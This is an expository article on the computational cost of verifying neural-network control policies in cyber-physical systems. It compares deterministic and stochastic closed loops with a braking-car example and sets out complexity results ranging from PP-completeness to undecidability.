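# Verifying learned control policies in time-critical cyber-physical systems: the cost of checking deterministic and stochastic cases

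## What is being checked: controller, physical process, requirement and deadline

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls through sensors and actuators. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers. In some of these systems the control rule is now a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the network to increase that reward. Such controllers can perform very well, but *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists unstable behaviour that ends in crashes among their risks.

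Somebody therefore has to check the network before it steers a car or an aircraft, and some designs also require a check in the milliseconds before each action. One rule of thumb is that deterministic solutions take little computation to check and that stochastic ones, which involve chance, do not. Whether this is right depends largely on what is being checked, which includes more than the network.

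### The control loop

A controlled system works in a cycle. Sensors measure the state of the physical process, such as a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. The policy, or controller, maps the measurement to an action, such as a brake pressure, and actuators carry it out. The physical process, which control engineers call the plant, then enters a new state, and the sensors measure again after a fixed interval called the control period. The policy and plant together form the closed loop, so named because each action affects the state in which the next action is taken.

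Because of this feedback, analysing the network alone is not enough. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Ordinary tools for analysing neural networks can check a single decision, establishing that the network never outputs "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise, without any description of the surroundings. But a policy that passes this check at every step may still cause a collision, because small errors add up over a long run.

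Reasoning about the whole loop requires a model, which is a description of the plant and its surroundings that lets us compute the next state or its probability distribution. In the simplest case, the model is a function f, and one step of the loop is s′ = f(s, π(s)), where s is the current state, π is the policy and s′ is the next state. The horizon is the number of steps over which the requirement must hold.

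In this invented example with round numbers, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its lane. Every 20 milliseconds, a learned emergency-braking controller reads the speed and the gap and outputs a deceleration between zero and 8 m/s². Full braking from 20 m/s takes 20/8 = 2.5 seconds and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, so the horizon is 2.5 seconds, or 125 steps. The physical model is basic kinematics. In a step of length Δ with deceleration a, the speed v falls by aΔ and the gap shrinks by vΔ − ½aΔ², until the car stops. If a computer needs 10 microseconds to simulate one step, including running the controller's network, a whole run takes 1.25 milliseconds.

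### The requirement

A requirement is a statement that is true or false of a whole run. Engineers often write it in a temporal logic, a formal language for properties of signals over time. Corso and colleagues give two examples: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, and a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Because the second example has a time limit, a 100-second run is enough to determine whether the requirement is met. If the vehicle only had to arrive eventually, no finite run could show a violation, since it might still arrive later.

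The braking car must meet two conditions. It must not touch the obstacle within the 125 steps, and at the last step the gap must exceed v²/16 metres, the distance it still needs to stop from speed v under full braking. The first condition alone is too weak. Suppose the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, which leaves 5 metres to spare, and the network does nothing for thirteen control periods and then brakes fully. The car travels 5.2 metres during the wait. At step 125 it is still 7 centimetres from the obstacle, but it is moving at about 2 m/s and needs another 27 centimetres to stop. With both conditions, a wait of thirteen periods fails and a wait of twelve passes, since the car then stops 20 centimetres short of the obstacle.

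This requirement does not refer to the network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends specifying requirements this way, for the system as a whole. It may be impossible to write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "keep a minimum distance from any object" is easy to state for the whole vehicle. A high reward in training does not replace the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) notes that rewards are generally not expressive enough to encode complex safety requirements, so a trained policy needs a separate check.

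### Verification, testing and the search for failures

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to establish, and answers yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a run that breaks the property. A yes covers every run that the models allow. Marzari and colleagues are surely right that testing cannot by itself rule out rare failures, since it covers only the runs that somebody tried.

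Other methods search for failures deliberately, and Corso and colleagues classify these methods by goal. The symbol x denotes all the disturbances in one run, such as gusts, sensor errors or a pedestrian's steps.

- Falsification searches for any x that makes the system break its requirement.
- Most-likely-failure analysis searches among the breaking disturbances for the one with the highest probability density.
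- Failure probability estimation computes the chance that an x drawn at random breaks the requirement.

A search that finds a failure proves that the controller violates its requirement. If the search finds none, there may still be failures in cases it didn't test, though confidence in the controller grows with the amount of searching.

Sources define verification and validation differently. In systems engineering and at the National Academies, verification checks whether a system was built correctly, and validation checks whether it was the right system to build. Seshia and colleagues extend "formal verification" to simulation methods that search for violations without guaranteeing to find them. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, classes both sampling and formal proof as validation. For learned controllers, a definition between these is the most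 useful. Verification here means establishing, under stated assumptions, that a requirement holds for all the runs covered or with a stated probability. Under this definition, an estimate from simulated runs or test drives counts as verification only if it comes with a statement of its possible error, even if a thousand drives succeed.

How much of this can be strictly proved depends partly on the network's size. Corso and colleagues observe that analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions of parameters are generally too large for this. The National Academies conclude that for large vision networks, "verification is forced to rely on testing". A braking network that takes two numbers as input is small enough for proof, but the camera software that supplies those numbers probably is not.

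### Where chance enters the loop

A closed loop is deterministic if the starting state fixes the whole run, which requires both the policy and the plant to be free of chance. A deterministic policy always outputs the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random, so it may act differently on the same observation. The plant may also respond to an action in only one way, or in several ways with different probabilities. Sensor noise counts as part of the plant because it arises outside the policy.

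| Policy | Plant and sensors | Braking example | Runs from one known start |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | deterministic | fixed network, dry road, exact sensors | one |
| deterministic | random | fixed network, patches of ice | many, each with a probability |
| random | deterministic | network draws its brake level by lot, dry road | many, each with a probability |
| random | random | network draws its brake level by lot, patches of ice | many, each with a probability |

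Only a deterministic policy combined with a deterministic plant gives a deterministic loop. Gross and Spieker trained a network to move a chicken across a busy road in a simplified version of the video game Freeway, then made the policy deterministic for their analysis by always taking its most likely action. The chicken reached the other side with probability 0.7, and all the remaining randomness came from the game.

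When the controller and the physical process are both random, their probabilities multiply. In an example by Gross and Spieker, the policy picks the action "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from state A to state B with probability 0.2, so the loop moves from A to B with probability 0.06. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the check does not need to distinguish the controller's randomness from that of the process.

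The article *Determinism* emphasises that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines a model's inputs and behaviour. For example, a simulator with a random-number generator is deterministic if the generator's seed counts as an input, because the same inputs then always produce the same run; otherwise it is stochastic. Corso and colleagues use the deterministic description when they treat a run as a function of the disturbances x, so chance enters only when x is drawn.

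*The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that the differential equations of physics and single-threaded programs are both deterministic models, but that cyber-physical systems combine such models in a way that does not preserve determinism. One reason is that the car's motion depends on when the brake command arrives, while the text of a program does not usually determine how long the program takes to run. Calling the braking loop deterministic therefore assumes, among other things, that every action arrives exactly on schedule, every 20 milliseconds.

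Training usually starts from random weights and tries random actions, so two training sessions may well produce different networks. Once training has stopped, however, the network is a fixed list of numbers, and the check applies to that list regardless of how training produced it. Seshia and colleagues call this "freezing" the training process, and warn that a large network is still hard to model afterward. If the system keeps learning in use, the check has to allow for future changes or be repeated as they occur.

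A policy may also remain random after its weights have stopped changing. Developers often train a random policy, because learning requires varied actions, and then remove the randomness before deployment. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that applications often require deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. Developers switch off the noise around an underlying action if the actions are continuous, or have the policy always take the most likely action if they are discrete. The result is a new policy that needs its own check, because it may visit different states.

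Gross and Spieker's results show how much the deterministic and random versions of a policy can differ. In a version of Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, they computed the probability that one trained network would eventually collide. It was 0.0 when the network always took its most likely action and 1.0 when actions were drawn from the network's own probabilities. The gap can be this large because "eventually" sets no time limit, so even a small chance of a wrong move can grow to certainty if the game goes on long enough. Anyone who checked the deterministic version and deployed the random one would have expected no collisions from a policy that was certain to collide. In the two other games they tested, the two versions had equal probabilities of crossing the road (0.7) and of colliding within the time limit (0.84).

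There is evidence that turning off a policy's noise usually does not harm average performance. In the experiments in *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), on simulated bodies that learn to balance and walk, it rarely hurt, and the effect was pronounced in some tasks, such as one with a humanoid whose run ended when it fell. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) gives a bound for one kind of training, in which noise of size σ disturbs the d parameters of a deterministic policy. Average performance with and without noise differs by at most a term that depends on L√d·σ, where L measures how sharply performance changes with the parameters. Montenegro and colleagues prove, under assumptions on the noise and the learning problem, that their training method converges to the best deterministic policy that meets its constraints. But those constraints limit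 expected cost, so they may barely distinguish a controller that fails in one run out of 10,000 from one that fails in ten, even if only the first is acceptable in a car.

### Deadlines for the car and deadlines for the check

A control task is usually called time-critical if its requirement contains a deadline. Liu, Lu and colleagues, in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as deadline-safe if, from every starting state in a given set, the run enters the target set within T steps and never enters an unsafe state. They distinguish this from speed. Developers tend to reward a network for arriving as soon as possible, but a network can exploit such a reward in unwanted ways, so a fast controller may miss a deadline that a slower one meets. The braking car also has a deadline, although its requirement is stated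 only in terms of distance. With the obstacle 30 metres ahead, a controller that does nothing at first has twelve control periods, about a quarter of a second, before full braking must begin.

The check itself can also have a deadline. If a computer in the car tests each action before the brakes carry it out (a runtime check), it must finish within the 20-millisecond control period and leave enough of that time for the network and the brakes. One simulated run takes 1.25 milliseconds, which fits. A thousand runs, one after another, take 1.25 seconds, during which an unbraked car at 20 m/s travels 25 metres, its full stopping distance. That delay hardly matters if the same thousand runs are done in an office before the car is sold.

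The effort of a check can be measured in computation, number of runs and real time lost. Computation is the processor time and memory the check uses. Gross and Spieker needed 146 seconds to check the deterministic version of the Crazy Climber policy and 1,313 seconds for the random one, mainly because randomness made five times as many states reachable. The number of runs matters most when the evidence comes from repetition. A million simulated runs of the braking car take about 21 minutes on a single processor, but a million emergency stops on a test track are not feasible. Real time lost is the time the system spends waiting for an answer. At full speed, the car travels 40 centimetres in each control period it waits. Extra processors can shorten the wait when the runs are independent, but they do not reduce the number of runs needed for a given degree of confidence.

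## Why one run settles a deterministic case and not a random one

Suppose the road is dry, the sensors are exact, and the braking car starts at 20 m/s with the obstacle 30 metres ahead. These facts determine the whole run, so one simulation of its 125 steps, which takes 1.25 milliseconds, shows whether the controller meets the requirement. Doubling the horizon doubles the checking time. A second simulation would add nothing because it would pass through the same states.

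Now suppose that in each control period the tyres either grip or slip, with known probabilities. There are two possible runs after one step, four after two, and about 4 × 10³⁷ after 125. One simulation follows one of them. If it ends in a collision, the engineer knows that the controller can fail, but not how often. Simulating every run at 1.25 milliseconds each would take more than 10²⁷ years.

The failure probability is a sum over all the failing runs, in which each run contributes the product of its step probabilities:

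P(failure within H steps) = Σ p(s₀ → s₁) · p(s₁ → s₂) · … , summed over the failing runs.

*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) defines the chance of reaching a target state within a fixed number of steps as a sum over the runs that reach it, where each run contributes the product of its transition probabilities. A deterministic loop has only one run, and every transition in it has probability 1, so the sum is 1 if that run reaches the target in time and 0 if it doesn't.

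A sum with 10³⁷ terms can be quick to compute. For example, the probability that 125 fair coins all land heads is 2⁻¹²⁵, and calculating it doesn't require listing the outcomes. The number of runs alone therefore doesn't prove that random loops take a lot of computation to check. Proving that requires showing that no shortcut works in general. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory they need grows with the length of the input, comes close to showing this.

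### Plans, and two ways to describe a system

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk give the most relevant results in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998). They consider a system with a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a probability for each state that an action can lead to. A plan is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the probability that it reaches a goal state. Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding whether the value of a given plan exceeds a threshold θ. For a controller, the plan is the policy and the system is the plant. The goal state can be an undesirable one, such as a collision.

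The running example is building a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Under the plan "dig, dig, build", a moat exists after two attempts with probability 3/4, so the plan's value is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. This plan is a fixed sequence of actions that stays the same whatever happens.

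An acyclic plan can react to events but never returns to an earlier step. For example, a builder who stops digging once there is a moat, and gives up after three attempts, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs 1.75 times on average. A looping plan can repeat steps without limit, and a builder who keeps trying until the castle stands succeeds with probability 1. Littman and colleagues also consider partially ordered plans, which leave the order of some steps open. Such a plan's value can mean its value under the best order, under the worst order, or averaged over all orders.

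The difficulty of evaluation depends heavily on how the system is described. An explicit description lists every state and gives, for each action, a table of the probabilities of moving between any two states. A compact description uses variables and a rule for updating each of them. Suppose the 30 metres of road in front of the car consist of one-metre stretches, each either icy or dry. Thirty true/false variables describe the road compactly, but an explicit list needs 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and a table of transitions between them has about 10¹⁸ entries. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the description, so a method that is fast relative to the explicit list may be far too slow relative to the thirty variables.

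### The cost of checking a given plan

A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square. The class P contains the yes/no problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" answer has such a proof.

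A problem is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) if some polynomial-time program that flips coins answers "yes" on more than half of its possible runs exactly when the correct answer is yes. The majority can be tiny, for example one run out of 2¹⁰⁰, so running the program a few times doesn't reveal the answer. PL is similar, but the program may use only memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

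A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it. A fast method for a complete problem would therefore give a fast method for the whole class. In the results of Littman and colleagues, each problem is complete for the class shown:

| Plan | Checking, states listed | Checking, compact description | Finding, states listed | Finding, compact description |
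|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed sequence | PL | PP | NP | NP^PP |
| acyclic | PL | PP | NP | NP^PP |
| looping | PL | PSPACE | NP | PSPACE |
| partially ordered, worst order | co-NP | co-NP^PP | NP | NP^PP |

NP^PP contains the problems that an NP program could solve if it could also get instant answers to PP problems, and co-NP^PP is the corresponding class for proofs of "no" answers. The classes form the chain PL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE. Nobody has proved that the classes above P are larger than P, but most complexity theorists believe they are, and all the hardness claims below depend on that belief.

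Littman and colleagues place the problem of checking a fixed sequence in P when the system is deterministic and has a compact description, which matches the single simulation of the braking car. When the system is random, the class rises to PP. If the random system's states are listed instead, the problem is only in PL, which is inside P. But listing them can take exponential work, because a compact description with n variables can stand for 2ⁿ states.

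The deterministic check may gain little from parallel processors, because it is P-complete and theorists doubt that parallelism can greatly speed up such problems. In the braking example, the computer needs the state after step 59 before it can simulate step 60. Problems in PL can be solved very quickly in parallel, so a small random system with listed states may gain more from extra processors than one long deterministic run.

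A trained network is a compact description because it computes an action for any state instead of listing an action for every state. Littman and colleagues extend their result to compactly described acyclic plans, including those that choose some steps at random, and show that checking them is still PP-complete if the number of steps stays polynomial. Their proof that the problem is in PP requires only that each step can be simulated quickly, so it also covers a neural network with a fixed horizon, whether or not the network chooses its actions at random.

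### Three coin flips

A small case shows why checking a random system amounts to counting. Suppose that three fair coin flips decide the disturbances in one emergency stop. Let x₁ = 1 if there is ice on the first part of the road, x₂ = 1 if there is ice on the second part, and x₃ = 1 if the brake command arrives late. Probabilities of one half are far too high for a real car, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The car can cope with ice or with a late command, but not with both, so the run fails if

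(x₁ or x₂) and x₃.

Of the eight equally likely outcomes, four have x₃ = 1, and one of those four has no ice. The other three (101, 011 and 111) fail, so the failure probability is 3/8 = 0.375.

*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 1997), an earlier conference version of the work, turns such a formula into a two-step system. The system first moves to one of the eight outcomes, each with probability 1/8. It then moves with certainty to one final state if the outcome satisfies the formula and to another if it doesn't. If the first final state stands for failure, the system's failure probability is exactly the fraction of outcomes that satisfy the formula.

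Nothing here depends on the particular formula. With n coin flips there are 2ⁿ outcomes, and

failure probability = (number of outcomes that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ.

The 1998 version of the compact description uses one variable for each coin flip, one for each clause of the formula (a group of conditions joined by "or"), one for the whole formula, and one to record that the evaluation is over. The braking formula has two clauses, (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, so its description needs seven variables. Each further coin flip adds only one variable but doubles the number of outcomes.

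A program that could quickly compute the failure probability of any compactly described system could therefore also quickly count the satisfying outcomes of any formula, by multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ. This counting problem is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting how many runs of a polynomial-time program end in "yes". Deciding only whether the failure probability exceeds 1/2 still requires deciding whether a majority of outcomes satisfy the formula, a problem called MAJSAT, which is PP-complete.

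A few yes/no questions about whether the number of failing outcomes reaches a threshold are enough to recover the exact count. In the braking example, at least two outcomes fail, at least three fail, but fewer than four do, so the count is three. With n flips, n + 1 questions always suffice, because each one halves the range of possible counts. Deciding thresholds exactly is therefore about as hard as computing the probability.

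The translation also works in the other direction, so checking a random system is no harder than counting. Littman and colleagues replace each random step with equally likely branches, which form a tree. A transition with probability 3/4, for example, becomes three branches out of four. If every probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵇ and the run has h steps, the tree has 2ᵇʰ equally likely ends. The failure probability is the fraction of these ends at which the system has failed.

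If the three flips are known in advance, the checker evaluates the formula once, but if they are random, it must count the flip outcomes that make the formula true. This is the difference between P and PP, and it arises even over a short horizon, since the plan in the 1998 proof has a single step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that measuring how often networks with memory break a property is #P-hard (at least as hard as every problem in #P), even with a horizon of one step.

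### Checking a controller and finding one

Designers also have to find a controller before anyone can check it. In a deterministic system with a compact description, checking a fixed sequence of actions is in P, while finding a short sequence that works is NP-complete, since a program could guess the sequence and then simulate it once. In a stochastic system, checking each guess requires counting the random outcomes in which it succeeds, which is why finding a plan is NP^PP-complete.

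Suppose the braking car can choose between two lanes, and the lane determines whether there is ice on the first part of the road. In the lane with x₁ = 1, the run fails whenever the command is late, which has probability 1/2. In the lane with x₁ = 0, it fails only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, which has probability 1/4. This one choice requires two counts, one for each lane. With k such choices there are 2ᵏ combinations, each with its own failure probability.

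Training searches for a controller but does not guarantee the best one or even an acceptable one. The verifier only has to check the result. For a deterministic loop with a known start, a network that took months to train may take only a millisecond to check. For a random loop, checking is still hard. Since NP lies inside PP, checking a given plan in a random system is, in the worst case, at least as hard as finding a short plan in a deterministic one.

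Even when the states are listed, the best plan can be hard to find. Littman and colleagues note that finding it takes polynomial time if the plan may be as large as the list of states, but is NP-complete if the plan must be much smaller. A small plan has to use the same action in many different states, and it is hard to work out how to do so without losing performance. Designers of small networks face a similar difficulty.

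If some probabilities are known only as ranges, the checker may also have to choose values from those ranges before counting. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) considers a driving system in which a network's probability for a red light lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and its probability for braking between 0.6 and 0.9. Logical rules combine these outputs into a conclusion. Finding the highest and lowest probability of that conclusion may require trying every combination of endpoints, 2ⁿ for n outputs, and solving a counting problem for each. An engineer who doesn't know the exact chance of ice would face the same kind of problem.

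### How far the result reaches

PP-completeness concerns exact thresholds. A rough estimate of the failure probability is much easier to get, because simulating one random run takes about as much computation as simulating a deterministic one. Littman and colleagues point out that a program can generate the next state by flipping coins for one variable at a time, even if the system has too many states to list. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of runs, not the number of states or coin flips. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) proposes sampling possible surroundings and paths for a vehicle with uncertain perception, because checking its policy exactly takes exponential time.

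Sampling works well for a probability such as 0.375. It cannot tell whether a probability lies just above or just below the threshold, and it handles very rare failures poorly. If exactly one of 2⁵⁰ outcomes fails, a million simulated runs will almost certainly miss it. No other method can be fast in every such case unless P equals NP, because a fast estimate that was always correct to within a factor of two would distinguish a system with one failing outcome from a system with none, and so solve an NP-complete problem. In safety applications, the acceptable failure probability is usually far below what a modest number of runs can measure.

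Sometimes the engineer only wants to know whether failure is possible at all. This is a search problem, because one failing outcome, such as 101 in the braking example, is enough to settle it. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) show the difference between finding a violation and counting violations, using a small two-input network that should never produce a negative output. The input (1, 0) produces one, so the network violates the property. To find out how often this happens, they check a grid of 10,201 inputs and find 8,951 violations, or 87.7%. For neural networks in general, deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete, and they prove that counting the violations is #P-complete.

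If a search replaces the count, a controller that fails in one outcome out of a billion gets the same answer as one that fails in half of them. For the braking car, requiring that no combination of ice and delay ever cause a collision might rule out every controller, including ones that most engineers would accept.

Even a random system is easy to check if it is of moderate size and its states are listed explicitly. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) notes that linear algebra gives the probability of reaching a target in a finite Markov chain in polynomial time. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (2001), notes that a plan's long-run average reward can likewise be found by solving linear equations if the states are listed. Gross and Spieker checked random policies within minutes in games small enough for this kind of calculation.

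A compact description with an enormous number of states may still be easy to check, because completeness concerns the worst case. Holtzen and colleagues describe a group of factories whose workers go on strike and return to work at random, with different probabilities at each factory. They compute the probability that all the factories are on strike at once within a given number of days. The established tools Storm and Prism did not get beyond 15 factories. Much of the difficulty came from the way these tools stored the problem. With ten factories, one standard representation of the transition probabilities already had 1.9 million nodes. But for a horizon of one day, the answer is just the product of the individual probabilities, p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. Holtzen and colleagues' own tool, Rubicon, uses the factories' independence and handled systems with about ten times as many states.

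In the *BaB-prob* (2025) tests, a verifier must decide whether a neural network keeps its correct answer with probability at least 0.95 when noise disturbs its input. The answers from two versions of the method and one competitor matched the reference results, with a limit of 120 seconds per case. The tests show that checking an exact probability threshold can be practical, but they covered only single decisions, so they provide little evidence about a controller that makes 125 decisions in a row.

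The difficulty of checking a random case also depends on the form of the failure condition. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that if every clause in a formula has at most k conditions, where k is fixed, an algorithm can solve the majority problem, which is to decide whether at least half of all outcomes satisfy the formula, in time proportional to the formula's length. The same is true of any other fixed fraction.

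A clause with three conditions on different variables is false for one outcome in eight. Six such clauses with no variables in common are all true with probability (7/8)⁶, or about 0.45, so fewer than half of the outcomes can satisfy a formula that contains them. If only a few such clauses can be chosen with no variables in common, every clause contains at least one variable from a small set, and trying every combination of values for that set simplifies the rest of the formula.

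This probably doesn't help much with safety. For a threshold of one in a billion, the same argument needs 156 separate clauses instead of six, and a formula with slightly fewer could leave hundreds of variables whose values must be tried. Akmal and Williams also show that adding one clause of unlimited length can make the majority problem hard again. Exact counting remains #P-complete even when no clause has more than two conditions.

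The one run that settles a deterministic case can be very long. For looping plans in compactly described systems, Littman and colleagues prove that checking is PSPACE-complete with or without chance, even if the plan repeats a single action forever. This is because n true/false variables have 2ⁿ combinations, and a deterministic loop may pass through all of them before it repeats. In the proof, the variables represent a computer's memory and each step of the loop carries out one step of a program, so the loop reaches its goal exactly when the program outputs yes. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) has a related result, that a neural network only four units wide can perform any computation if it is repeatedly applied to its own output.

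Simulation still needs little memory in such cases, because the computer stores only the current state, but the number of steps can be enormous. With 60 true/false variables, a loop may take 2⁶⁰ steps to repeat, and at 10 microseconds per step, simulating them all would take about 365,000 years. Ordinary long horizons are much more manageable. A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds for a year takes about 1.6 billion steps, which the same computer could simulate in under four and a half hours.

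## Checking a deterministic controller from every starting state

A safety requirement usually covers a region of starting states. The braking car has to stop whether the obstacle appears 30 or 40 metres ahead, and whether the car is travelling at 18 or 20 m/s. The region contains infinitely many starting states, and each run checks only one.

An engineer could simulate a fine grid of starts instead. With the gap in whole centimetres and the speed in whole centimetres per second, the region has 1,001 × 201 = 201,201 grid points. At 1.25 milliseconds per run, simulating them all takes a little over four minutes. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of points. A drone model with twelve state variables and 100 values for each has 10²⁴ grid points, which would take about 4 × 10¹³ years at that speed. Simulating a grid also leaves the starts between its points unchecked.

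### When the worst corner settles the region

In some loops a single run is still enough. A state with gap g and speed v is worse than another with gap g′ and speed v′ if g ≤ g′ and v ≥ v′. The loop is monotone if, after one control step, the worse of two states always leads to the worse successor. The corner with a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 20 m/s is worse than every other start in the region, so in a monotone loop the run from that corner stays worse than every other run at every step. A controller that always brakes fully gives a monotone loop, and from the worst corner it stops the car 5 metres short of the obstacle. Every other start then leaves at least 5 metres, so 1.25 milliseconds of simulation is enough to check the whole region.

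Few useful controllers meet this condition. Suppose a controller brakes hard near an obstacle and gently far from it. If two cars start at the same speed, the nearer one slows down more quickly, so the farther one is soon faster and the order breaks. Trained networks are even less likely to be monotonic. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the function that a typical control network computes as non-monotonic, non-convex and highly non-linear.

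A network can pass the check at every grid point and still hit the obstacle. One contrived example brakes fully at every speed except between 19.003 and 19.007 m/s, where it outputs zero. Full braking lowers the speed by 0.16 m/s per step, so a car that starts at 20 m/s goes from 19.84 to 19.68 and eventually from 19.04 to 18.88, skipping the faulty band. All four corners of the region pass the check, as do all 201,201 grid points, because their speeds remain whole centimetres per second until the car stops. But a car that starts 40 metres away at 19.005 m/s never brakes, and hits the obstacle after 2.1 seconds. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this fault, but it does not rule out narrow faults.

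### Why even one decision is hard to check

Most verification research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs max(0, x). A unit is active if x is positive, in which case it outputs x unchanged, and inactive if it outputs zero. For a single input, one pass of simple arithmetic determines which units are active and what the network outputs.

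Within a region of inputs, a node may be active for some inputs and inactive for others. Once the checker assumes a pattern of active and inactive nodes, the network becomes a linear function. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then quickly determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the property. But n nodes have up to 2ⁿ patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied aircraft networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns per network.

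The NP-completeness result mentioned earlier comes from their paper, and it rests on the fact that ReLU nodes can compute logic. Take the condition under which the car fails in the example with three coin flips, (x₁ or x₂) and x₃. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a small network computes it in two stages:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and

z = ReLU(y + x₃ − 1), which is 1 if both y and x₃ are 1.

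The inputs of a real network can also lie between 0 and 1. Two more nodes for each input exclude those values, since ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) equals ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. Some permitted input then makes z equal to 1 exactly when some combination of ice and delay makes the car fail. The construction works for any formula, so a fast method for checking networks would also solve formulas quickly.

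The original proof that the problem is in NP had a gap. A violating input must be short enough to serve as a proof, but it is a list of real numbers, which could need very many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) pointed out that the original proof lacked a bound on the number of digits, and its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proved one directly. The 2021 paper also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications.

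Others can easily confirm a violating input, but the evidence that a network is safe may be a case analysis with an enormous number of branches.

Finding every unsafe input is harder still. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari and colleagues prove that counting these inputs is #P-complete, using a reduction in which each satisfying assignment of a formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. Their exact counting method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the method halves the region and repeats the checks on each half, stopping when every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Each check is itself an NP-complete problem, and they report that the method becomes infeasible even for moderately large networks.

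### What the horizon adds

Over a fixed number of steps, a ReLU policy and a linear plant can be treated as one long ReLU network that contains a copy of the policy for each step. If the policy has 100 nodes, the network for a 125-step run has 12,500, and the number of possible activation patterns rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹²⁵⁰⁰. The problem remains NP-complete, but the worst case takes far longer to check.

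*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* notes that the question is undecidable when non-linear differential equations describe the plant, regardless of the controller, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Practical tools for such plants therefore compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also include unreachable ones. The braking car avoids this particular obstacle because its motion within each control step follows an exact formula.

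Removing the time limit makes the question undecidable, even with a trivial plant. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this using two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two whole-number counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it eventually stops.

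The proof builds a network whose three inputs are the current line number and the two counters. The network has a group of nodes for each instruction, and only the group for the current line changes the numbers. The outputs are the line number and counters after one step of the program, and the plant feeds them back as the next state. The loop reaches the target state, which stands for a collision, exactly when the program stops. Networks with six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough, and so are wider networks with a single hidden layer.

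The loop in this proof is deterministic and starts from one known state, (0, 0, 0). So without a time limit, no general method can settle even the case that one run was supposed to settle. The counters in the proof can grow without limit, but a real computer's memory is finite, so the question is decidable in principle on an actual machine. Even so, three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ combinations, about 8 × 10²⁸.

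Simulating from a known starting state will still eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but will never end if none is. Schilling and Zimmermann show that the same holds for whole regions of starting states with certain plants, including those that switch between several linear rules, as some models of adaptive cruise control do.

### Bounding the output and splitting the input

To check a single decision, most checkers compute bounds instead of examining each of the enormous number of patterns. They take an interval for each input, compute an interval for every node in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the output interval lies within the permitted range, the property holds for the whole input region.

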